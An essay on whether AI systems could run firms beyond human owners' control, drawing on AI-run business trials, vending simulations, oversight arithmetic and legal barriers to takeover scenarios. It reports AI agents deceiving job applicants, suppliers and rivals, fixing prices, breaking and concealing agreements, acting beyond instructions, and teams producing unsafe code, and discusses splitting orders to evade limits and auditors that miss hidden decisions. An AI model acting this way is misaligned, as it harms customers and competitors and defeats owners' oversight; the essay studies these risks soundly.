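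In other respects, a nominee is less useful to an AI system than to a criminal. Like a DAO's nominee, she could keep the money with little fear of a lawsuit, and LoPucki noted that she may refuse some orders or give in to the police. Each gives people some chance of regaining control, but only if she decides to defect or somebody becomes suspicious.

Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should allow a self-sustaining agent's funds to be frozen or seized, and that anyone who materially enables its deployment or benefits from it should stay liable. The two measures work well together against nominees, because liability makes fewer people willing to lend an agent their names, and freezing the funds works even if someone does.

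### Which checks stop an AI system?

The table sorts the barriers by how much human help an AI system has. The helper is someone willing to lend her name, and the last column describes an ordinary company with a real but passive owner.

| Barrier | AI system with no helper | AI system with one helper | AI-run firm with a passive human owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank identity and ownership checks | Stopped | Stopped only if the bank becomes suspicious | Not stopped |
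| Tax number | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Lease or insurance | Usually stopped | Depends on the landlord or insurer | Rarely stopped |
| Creating a digital wallet | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Exchanging digital money for dollars at a regulated business | Stopped | Stopped only if the business becomes suspicious | Not stopped |
| Freezing of stablecoins | Stopped once officials find the wallet | Stopped once officials find the wallet | Stopped once officials find the wallet |

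Identity checks can keep an isolated AI system out of most of the ordinary economy, though it could still buy computing power and trade with other software. If the system has a willing human helper, the checks mainly give the police the helper's name. They do nothing to slow the passive owner's battery company, which can sign contracts without anyone asking whether a human read them. The authorities could stop any of these firms by freezing its money, but they would first have to decide that the firm was dangerous.

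## AI systems that have run real businesses

An AI-run firm that gets a bank account still has to earn money. In the Production Web, companies adopt management software because it makes them more profitable, so the story can't start until AI systems manage at least some firms better than people do. Since 2025, several companies have put AI agents in charge of real businesses to test how well the agents manage them. The agents have made a profit from vending machines but lost money on a shop, a café and 15 online start-ups.

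### Vending machines

The first well-known trial took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they named Claudius, run a small lunchroom shop. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its instructions, which included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk with customers on the office messaging service.

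Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an AI agent that ran an office vending business and lost money. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but Anthropic still concluded that "we would not hire Claudius" to run such a business. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the startup had by then tried six models on seven machines, which people restocked, with total sales of a little over $14,000.

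In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December, Claudius ran on newer models and had software for keeping track of customers. It also had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss became rare. The models, tools and locations all changed during the trial, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI running one vending machine to give away its entire stock.

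### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a staffed shop when it opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that the startup signed a three-year lease and left the rest to Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna had a company credit card, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. It chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell some applicants that it was an AI system because it judged that telling them would make them harder to hire.

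KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes early mistakes with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An SFGate reporter found that after five months, $60,000 of the money remained and sales were far below the cost of running the AI system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the reporter's account of trying to buy an Olipop soda. The clerk couldn't sell it to him, so the reporter had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

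By December 2, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable public models. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows an unexplained figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet. If that is the remaining balance, the shop has lost about $74,000 in less than eight months, and the losses have been faster since September. An inexperienced human owner paying San Francisco rents might have lost as much, and no human manager has run the same shop for comparison.

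Luna may operate Andon Market but does not own it, although it told Sherwood News "I own and operate Andon Market" and an archived version of the shop's website calls it "AI-owned". Andon Labs holds the lease, supplied the money and, as Fortune (2026) reports, formally employs the staff. Legally, Luna is closest to an AI chief executive under a human board.

Accounts also differ on how much of the store Luna runs. According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks its board for help when tools break or the strategy is unclear. The SFGate reporter thought people still had to approve everything. Felix Carson, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI system with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the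 back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Even so, he considers Luna a decent manager, especially when employees need time off.

In August Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey), Luna warned the worker repeatedly and then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Headlines called this the first time an AI had fired a human, though legally Andon Labs fired the worker.

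### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Andon Labs signed the lease and gave it to Mona, which turned it into a list of urgent tasks, including registering a food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. PYMNTS also reports that Mona advertised jobs within days and went on to hire staff and negotiate with suppliers.

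Mona was much worse at ordering. Willison (2026) notes that it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, which the staff expected would make them explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. In the café's first weeks, food and drink sales exceeded $5,700, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that less than $5,000 of its original budget remained.

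Both businesses were still losing money in September. Andon Labs blames high rents and wages, but sees better management with each new model and expects both to become profitable, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the startup. That would fit the history of the vending machines. But Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in saying so, since it opened Pion, its platform for AI-run businesses, to outside users that month.

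### New companies and acquired ones

Andon Labs then tested whether AI agents could start their own businesses. In a trial that began on November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five online firms with $1,000 apiece. Each firm's resources included a US bank account, a debit card, a payment service and web hosting (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Nobody was allowed to help, and the agents couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers.

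In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents ran 15 firms for just over three days, and all 15 lost money. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per firm, largely because it spent little, including only $65 per firm on advertising. It sold nothing. But few human founders make a profit in their first three days either. The trial is better evidence that AI agents can set up a working business alone, once somebody has supplied the bank account, than that they can't run one.

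The AI company Skyfall instead bought three existing businesses for its agent, Steve-001, to run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7% at one of them, while revenue at another was still 3% below its level at purchase. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, and three firms are too few to show that Steve-001 caused the growth. Still, this trial is the closest to the Production Web, in which AI systems take over firms that already have products and customers. An agent might be good at running an established business even if it is bad at inventing one.

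### A year with a simulated vending machine

Testing AI agents on real businesses is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also built a simulation called Vending-Bench. In its current version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays a daily fee and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

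When Andon Labs started work on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, in late 2024, models could barely manage a sequence of actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its bank account as hacked and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline. The second version, Vending-Bench 2, is harder. Futurism reports average balances of just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so Opus 4.6 reached roughly 13% of that.

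In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182 in a version of the vending simulation with competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That score isn't directly comparable with scores from versions without competitors, because the agents were taking customers from one another. Even the best of these results left most of the possible profit unearned, though stronger models have come out since.

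Models' ability to complete long tasks is growing faster. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

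A manager who failed half the time would still ruin most businesses. A computer can also check the answers to METR's 27-hour tasks, whereas it became clear that few people wanted Luna's board games and soap dispensers only after Luna had bought them. Time horizons therefore probably overstate how soon AI systems will run shops well. They are a better guide to software companies, where version 1b of the Production Web begins.

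### Price-fixing and broken promises

Vending-Bench's competition, Arena, also gives some idea of how AI-run firms would treat each other. In the summer 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under false names. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

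Each seller has an incentive to undercut the others. Suppose customers on the street buy 300 bottles. If the three sellers split the sales equally at $2.15, each makes a $65 profit. If one charges $2.14 and attracts every customer, it makes $192 and the others make nothing.

TechFeed, a Japanese site citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't reveal this for a week. It also started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. Opus 5 also made the most money.

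Earlier models behaved similarly. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else, and it recruited three rival models into a price agreement. In other simulations by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also describes the model's plan to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then dictate the competitor's prices.

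Claude Opus 4.8, released between the two, mostly avoided such tactics but earned less. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, another Andon Labs post, suggests that fear of punishment restrained the model more than ethics did. The model declined one price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules". If this were typical, competition would make it a serious problem, because owners who chose models by how much they earned would favor the less honest ones. A model that behaves well only because it fears punishment might also misbehave once it expected to get away with it.

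The agents may have suspected that no real people would be hurt. Anthropic's tests found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, which is hard to reconcile with how Opus 5 behaved in Arena. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business, so models that misbehave in a simulation could also misbehave in a real business. His argument is a good reason for caution, but the published evidence of price-fixing comes from simulations, where there is no real risk of a fine.

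Christiano asked Critch why firms devoted to production would cooperate, and these results give a partial answer. AI agents readily proposed cooperation, but they broke their agreements as soon as cheating was profitable. They cheated customers, suppliers and rivals, mostly to increase their own firms' profits. Owners would have reason to worry about lawsuits, but the simulations don't show AI-run firms uniting against their owners.

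### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

A large company would need many AI agents, and a group of agents can behave worse than any of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The agents couldn't achieve both, because treating even the 27 sickest of the 100 test patients would bring the average to $1,445.

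In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all based on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients who had it. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but small for two weaker models.

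The main cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was failing to identify sick patients, or try to fix it. In the statistical analysis, differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. A programmer responsible for one module could do what the manager asked and still contribute to a program that let patients die.

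The size of the gap was hard to predict. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in this task. In ten consulting tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, while most of the newer models had smaller gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the pattern may differ for others.

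Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to write a safety specification for the whole system and give one agent authority to enforce it, including by changing the others' work. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. The finding matters for AI-run firms because a board that carefully tests one model would not learn how a company staffed by hundreds of copies will behave. In Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent already directs others that handle purchasing and customers.

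### What people still had to do

In every trial, a company was the legal party for the AI system's business. No AI system can hold a permit or a bank account in its own name, so where reports don't name the legal party, the table lists the company running the trial, on the assumption that it filled this role.

| Business | Lease, permits and accounts | Work that people did | Who covered the losses |
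|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic supplied the space; it and Andon Labs set up the shop | Restocked the machines | The companies running the trial |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs signed the lease and supplied the credit card | Served in the shop, corrected mistakes and carried out the dismissal | Andon Labs |
| Andon Café | Andon Labs signed the lease; Mona worked on the permits | Made and served the coffee | Andon Labs |
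| 15 online firms | Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts and cards | None while the firms were running | Andon Labs |
| Skyfall's three firms | Skyfall bought the businesses | Chose which businesses to buy | Skyfall |

Some of this help made up for Luna's weaknesses as a manager. For example, someone reminded it of its own policy, and a clerk stayed on the sales floor instead of checking something in the back. Better models should need less of this kind of help, but physical work such as restocking machines and making coffee will require people until robots can do it cheaply.

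Better AI models won't let Luna sign a lease or employ a clerk in its own name, but these legal tasks took little human effort. Once Andon Labs had signed the lease and opened the accounts, Luna and Mona could hire, buy and sell through the company, as an AI manager could at any ordinary firm. The losses reported so far came from bad purchases, expensive AI and a lack of customers, and none came from a landlord or supplier refusing to deal with a company because software ran it.

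Whether an AI-run shop stays open depends on both the AI's skill and the owner's legal rights. A shop that loses money every month needs someone to keep funding it, so Andon Labs can close Andon Market by adding no more money once the $100,000 runs out. A profitable shop would pay its own rent and AI costs. Andon Labs would still have the legal right to close it, but would have to choose to do so and give up the profit.

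## What human owners can still do

An owner who wants to stop a profitable AI-run firm has to use her legal powers. Some people think AI systems could bring about a catastrophe just by running firms, and they expect these powers to become useless even while humans still hold every share, but others trust human ownership and expect the powers to keep working.

In firms run by people, owners can often remove a manager who loses money, at least when a few owners hold enough shares to make the effort worthwhile. There is much less evidence that owners would remove a manager who makes money in a dangerous way.

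### The owner's powers

| Power | What the owner has to know | Time it takes | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the manager | That another manager would do better | Hours to decide, longer to find a replacement | The board, in a corporation; whoever runs the company's computers |
| Demand information | What to ask for | Days or weeks to read the answer | The company, or a court if the company refuses |
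| Take out profits | How much the company can spare | Very little | The board, in a corporation; the bank |
| Sue | What went wrong and who is responsible | Often years | Lawyers and a court |
| Sell | What the company is worth | Hours for listed shares, months for a whole firm | A buyer |
| Dissolve the company | That closing it is better than keeping it | Months or years | Creditors, sometimes a court, and someone to switch off the AI system |

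Stopping a firm takes less knowledge than directing it. The woman who inherited the battery company could decide she no longer trusts its AI system even if she knows nothing about lithium. To replace it with a better one, she would also have to judge the replacement.

Owners can have trouble getting reliable information about their company. Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement, but they usually need some evidence of mismanagement first. If the AI system writes the records, it also controls much of what they will find. Cash payments to an owner are a better check, because her bank can confirm that, say, $10 million arrived. But the system could have borrowed the money to keep her happy, so she would also need to look at the company's debts.

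Lawsuits are a poor remedy for mismanagement by an AI system. Shareholders normally sue directors or officers, but they can't sue an AI system. If they left every decision to it, there may be no human manager to blame.

Selling shares protects the owner but can improve the firm only indirectly. Henry Manne argued in 1965 that bad management lowers a company's share price until an outsider can profit by buying the company and replacing the managers. This works only if investors can see that the management is bad.

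### Owners and managers in human firms

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means gave the classic account of weak owners in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance and concluded that managers controlled 44% of them, and that those companies held 58% of the group's wealth. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, AT&T and US Steel, the largest shareholder had less than 1% of the shares. Shareholders could still vote, but the managers chose the candidates and collected the votes of shareholders who didn't attend.

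Small shareholders have good reason to leave decisions to the managers. If better management adds $100 million to a company's value, someone who owns 0.001% of it gains $1,000, and her vote contributes to that gain only if it changes the result. She would also have to do all the work of studying the question herself. Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that individual investors cast about 30% of their votes, compared with roughly 77% for institutions.

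Many people now own shares through index funds, which invest in every company on a list. This gives a few fund companies a lot of votes, but they compete on low fees and have little reason to spend money on supervision. In 2017 Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst reported that Vanguard, one of the largest fund companies, had about 15 people overseeing its stakes in some 13,000 companies. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, they could spend an average of a little over two hours a year on each company.

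The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has made it easier for funds to ignore the firms they own. In December 2026, the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that the manager of an index fund may agree with the fund not to vote its shares, even on mergers or contested board elections. The supplement cites an estimate that about 3% of shareholder meetings would have too few votes to be valid if index funds stayed away, so nearly all meetings would go ahead without some of the largest owners.

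Those owners have sometimes been decisive. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three board seats because the big index funds backed it. In 2017 five large investors pushed out Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Other attempts failed. The investor Nelson Peltz lost his campaign for board seats at Disney in 2024 (Torrenzano 2026, *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*). At Goldman Sachs, Hunter reports, about a third of the votes cast in 2025 opposed $80 million in bonuses for two executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote.

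People with legal authority over a firm can also use it and then be forced to back down. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without the people who supported him.

Owners' powers depend on rules that other people can change. A federal rule requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* proposed to abolish that rule and leave the matter to state law and each company's governing documents. Shareholders would keep their shares and votes but might lose a way of putting their own proposals to a vote.

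### Which findings apply to AI managers?

Berle and Means's finding should apply fully, because it depends on how widely the shares are held, not on who manages the company. Splitting the battery company among 100,000 investors would leave each of them with little reason to watch its AI system. The heiress doesn't have this problem, because she would receive the whole benefit of her vigilance.

Speed makes supervision harder for both owners and directors. An AI-run firm that makes 10,000 decisions a day makes 3.65 million between one annual meeting and the next. Human managers also act between meetings, but they work at a pace directors can roughly follow and can explain themselves in terms other people understand.

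When owners can't follow a manager's reasons, they have to judge the manager by results, as they do with most human executives. This works well enough for spotting poor performance, because anyone can compare a company's profits with those of its rivals, but it works badly for hidden risks. If the battery company's AI system skipped its fire tests, the company would look better than its competitors, and the owners would probably be pleased with the system, until a warehouse burned down.

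Boards often pay human executives partly in shares so that they gain when the owners do. This may not work with an AI system, which might not want money. But the system also won't want luxuries at the firm's expense, and an owner can test a copy of it on invented cases before appointing it, which she can't do with a human candidate.

Dismissing an AI chief executive could be easier than dismissing Sam Altman was at OpenAI, because the AI has no loyal colleagues who will resign in protest. It could be harder if the same system also does the purchasing, engineering and accounts, because removing it means losing the whole workforce on the same day. The owner needs a replacement ready before she acts, preferably one from another developer, since a copy of the old system would probably make the same mistakes.

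### When AI advises the voters

By 2026 some large investors were using AI to help them decide how to vote their shares. Investors usually vote by proxy, sending in instructions without attending the meeting, and many follow the recommendations of two advisory firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. JPMorgan's asset management business, which according to Torrenzano manages more than $7 trillion, replaced both firms with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, for its American votes. Banking Dive reports that the bank planned to complete the change in the first quarter of 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026) says that Wells Fargo also uses AI to guide its votes.

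People still have a part in AI-assisted proxy voting. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes Proxy IQ as analyzing more than 3,000 annual meetings and giving recommendations to portfolio managers. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the head of the SEC's investment management division welcomed AI agents for this work but said that people need to review what the agents produce. He also said that overriding any default takes a lot of effort, which is a reason to doubt that reviewers will often disagree with the agents.

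AI could help owners vote better. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, trained a machine-learning model on past shareholder votes at American companies. For each new proposal, the model predicted how the share price would move over three days if it passed and if it failed, then recommended the outcome with the higher predicted price. In close votes between 2020 and 2024, returns were about one percentage point higher when shareholders had voted as the model recommended. They did so only 53% of the time, partly because they supported management too often.

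This finding has limited relevance to dangerous firms because the model recommends what investors will like within three days of the vote. If the battery company's AI system were profitable and its skipped tests were secret, such a model would presumably recommend keeping the system. An owner who cares about fires, or about anything else that the share price doesn't reflect, would have to give her voting software a different goal.

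Software can follow such instructions fairly well. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, gave an AI model ISS's guidelines and found that it matched ISS's recommendations on 75% of shareholder proposals. The model and ISS disagreed more often at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant, which may mean that those companies had influenced ISS. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes a language model that learns each investor's preferences and votes for her. This would address the problem Berle and Means identified, because small shareholders would no longer have to spend time reading company reports.

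The paper calls such representatives "incorruptible", which seems too hopeful. Estin, Capuano and Fallati, in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, asked four chatbots how they would have voted in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. The chatbots fully supported management 37% of the time on average, although management had won 59% of the contests. When asked the same question at different times and places, individual chatbots changed their vote at least once in 38% of the contests. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, while leading news outlets made up 6%. Estin and colleagues work for a consultancy that advises companies on such contests, and they suggest studying whether companies should issue more press releases to influence the chatbots.

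The AI system running a company could write a thousand press releases overnight, and it would also prepare the accounts and the reports to the board. The owner's software would therefore learn about the system mostly from what the system wrote. Estin and colleagues expect even custom-built voting tools to rely on the major language models, so one model might run a company, describe its performance and advise the shareholders on whether to keep it. This could be a problem even if the copies didn't conspire, since they might all accept the same bad argument.

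Still, the chatbots sided with management much less often than real shareholders did. If that tendency lasted, an AI adviser would make it easier for owners to replace a manager, whether the manager was a person or an AI system.

Owners can also give up their votes without using AI. SEC staff have approved programs at ExxonMobil, Goldman Sachs and Tesla that let individual shareholders sign up once to vote automatically as the board recommends. Hunter reports that investors made little use of such programs in 2026. If a board followed its AI system's advice on most questions, shareholders in these programs would in effect be voting as the system advised on those questions.

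A different kind of program lets fund investors choose a voting policy. Vanguard offers one for about $4 trillion in assets (Vanguard, 2026). *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion had joined by July, which is less than 4% of the eligible assets. Participation has grown more than sixfold in a year, so more owners want a say than the old turnout figures suggest. However, 38% of the enrolled assets are under a policy of siding with the board.

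### Two hours a week

Suppose the heiress decides to supervise the battery company for two hours a week. Its AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, or 70,000 a week. If she needs two minutes to understand each one, she can review 60 a week, fewer than one in a thousand. Reviewing 1% of them would take more than 23 hours a week.

The table shows the chance that at least one bad decision turns up in what she reads, if she picks decisions at random.

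| Bad decisions in the week | Chance in a 1% sample (700 decisions) | Chance in two hours (60 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 70 | 51% | 6% |
| 700 | 99.9% | 45% |

An owner who checks a random 1% of an AI system's decisions can catch repeated mistakes. If the system mistreats one customer in every hundred, she will almost certainly find out within a week. But she has a 99% chance of missing a single disastrous decision, and approving a faulty battery just once could be enough to burn down a warehouse.

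These figures also assume that she recognizes a bad decision when she reads it. If she recognizes only half of them, her chance of noticing at least one of the 70 in a 1% sample falls from 51% to 30%. Some dangers arise only from several decisions combined. The system might choose a cheaper part, shorten a test and allow faster charging, each for a sensible reason, and together these could cause the fire. A 1% sample has a one-in-a-million chance of including all three.

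She could instead set limits in advance, such as a maximum of $100,000 for any payment and a ban on selling untested batteries. A limit covers all 70,000 decisions and takes none of her time once it is in place. But it works only against dangers she thought of, and the system could get around the payment limit by splitting a $3 million lithium purchase into 30 orders. She could prevent this by also capping weekly spending. The bank would have to enforce both spending limits, because a seller who doesn't know about them can usually hold the company to its contract.

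Limits that require her approval can overwhelm her too. If one decision in a thousand needs her signature, she gets 70 requests a week, which take 140 minutes. She would have to raise the limits, work longer or approve requests without reading them, as Critch's overwhelmed board members may have done.

An AI auditor could read every decision. Suppose 70 of the week's 70,000 decisions are bad, and the auditor flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The owner would then have 762 flagged decisions, 63 of them bad. In two hours she could read 60 of the flagged decisions and would find about five bad ones, roughly 80 times as many as she would find by reading 60 decisions at random.

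Reducing false alarms would help the owner more than catching the last few bad decisions. If the auditor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the good decisions, about 28 of the 60 decisions she read would be bad. If it instead caught every bad decision but kept its original false alarm rate, she would find only five or six bad ones.

This method works less well if the auditor shares the manager's blind spots. When both use the same model, the auditor is most likely to pass the decisions that the manager wrongly considers safe. The owner should therefore choose the auditor herself, get it from a different developer and let it see evidence that the manager didn't write, such as bank statements and readings from the warehouse's heat sensors. She could also test it by planting 20 bad decisions a week and counting how many it finds. But this would only measure how well the auditor detects mistakes she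 can invent, and a manager trying to hide something might be much better at inventing them.

With so little time, her best plan is probably to set limits against the few disasters she can name, use an auditor for everything else, and spend some of her two hours checking decisions the auditor passed. This could give a part-time owner much more control than Berle and Means's shareholders had. She would also depend on AI for nearly everything she knows about her company.

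### Firms that people can't do without

An owner who finds something wrong, and has the legal right to stop it, may still be unable to because too many people need what the firm makes. An owner can close a single battery company because its customers can buy batteries elsewhere. But the owners of all the firms that supply food and electricity could not close them together, even if a court approved it the same day.

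Suppose ten AI-run firms each supply a tenth of a region's electricity, and each can raise its output by 15% in an emergency. If one closes, the other nine can produce 103.5% of what the region needs. If two close, the remaining eight can produce only 92%, and there are power cuts. One owner can therefore safely shut down her firm if the other nine stay open. But if the same dangerous AI system runs all ten, the power to dissolve a company is of little use against it, because stopping the system would mean closing them all.

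Even if people depend on the power stations too much to close them, the owners could replace the managers and keep the stations running. The American government did something like this with the insurer AIG in 2008. It considered AIG too important to fail, so the Federal Reserve lent the company $85 billion, the government took a stake of nearly 80%, and a new chief executive took over.

Replacing the manager works only if someone else can do the job. AIG could hire another insurance executive, but a region whose engineers had all retired would need either another AI system it could trust or time to train people. If each of the ten power firms took six months to change managers, and only one could change at a time, the process would take five years. Governments could shorten it by keeping spare capacity, trained staff and manual controls, but these cost money every year and produce nothing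 until somebody needs them. A firm competing on price would have little reason to pay for them unless the law required it.

### How much control do the shares give?

The history of passive shareholders supports the view that AI systems would only need to run firms, not own them. For a century, most owners of large companies have supervised them very little, and in 2026 American regulators made it easier for them to do even less. When owners do act, they are often responding to poor returns or high executive pay, and a firm run by a profitable but dangerous AI system wouldn't have those problems.

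There is a good case that human ownership keeps firms serving people even when the owners are passive. Passive shareholders kept their legal powers, and one determined investor with 0.02% of the shares could persuade them to use those powers. Managers generally paid shareholders who didn't watch them closely, and if Christiano is right, AI systems that do what their owners want would also pay them.

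The second argument seems stronger for a single firm with an attentive owner, competitors that could take over its customers, and a court willing to enforce the owner's decisions. It becomes much weaker when the same few models run most firms and people can't live without what those firms produce. Owners who want to keep control would have to arrange for replacements before then, while the firms are still profitable and nothing seems wrong.

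A human owner still needs AI she can trust, since no person can read 70,000 decisions a week. Ownership lets her choose which system that is, so she doesn't have to trust the one that runs her company if she can find an honest AI auditor and has the power to act on its reports.

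## How each story changes if the barriers hold

Governments could try to protect human owners by law, for example by forbidding AI systems to own firms or requiring a person to manage each one. If such laws worked, they would end some catastrophe stories early but hardly change others. Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process explains why. A law stops a story only if it blocks a step that nobody else can take. If a nominee, a passive owner or a foreign company can take the step instead, the story continues.

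### Four barriers

An ownership ban would stop AI systems from owning anything and require every firm to have human owners at the end of its ownership chain. A manager ban would require a human to make or approve every major decision in a firm. An identity rule would bar banks, brokers and currency exchanges from serving any customer who couldn't name a human responsible for the account. The last barrier is an ownership ban in every country but one. That country would let AI systems and ownerless firms hold property, and its companies could trade everywhere.

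The table covers the case where nobody can break these laws openly but people can still look for ways around them. Nobody seems to have measured how much such laws would slow the events in these stories, so the delays are rough judgments. Critch gives few dates, but in version 1a most of the automated companies replace all their workers within a few years, and version 1d takes about two years.

| Story | Barrier | Step that breaks | What could replace it | Delay | Who holds power at the end |
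|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web 1a–1c | Ownership ban | None | Nothing needed | None | AI systems; people keep the shares |
| Production Web 1a–1c | Manager ban | Software takes over from managers | Managers who approve whatever it recommends | Years, if they really review decisions | Human managers, or AI systems if approval is a formality |
| Production Web 1a–1c | Identity rule | Companies leave the banks (1a, 1b) | Automated banks, as in 1c | Little | AI systems; people keep the shares |
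| Production Web 1a–1c | Ownership ban, one exception | None | Nothing needed | None | AI systems; people keep most shares |
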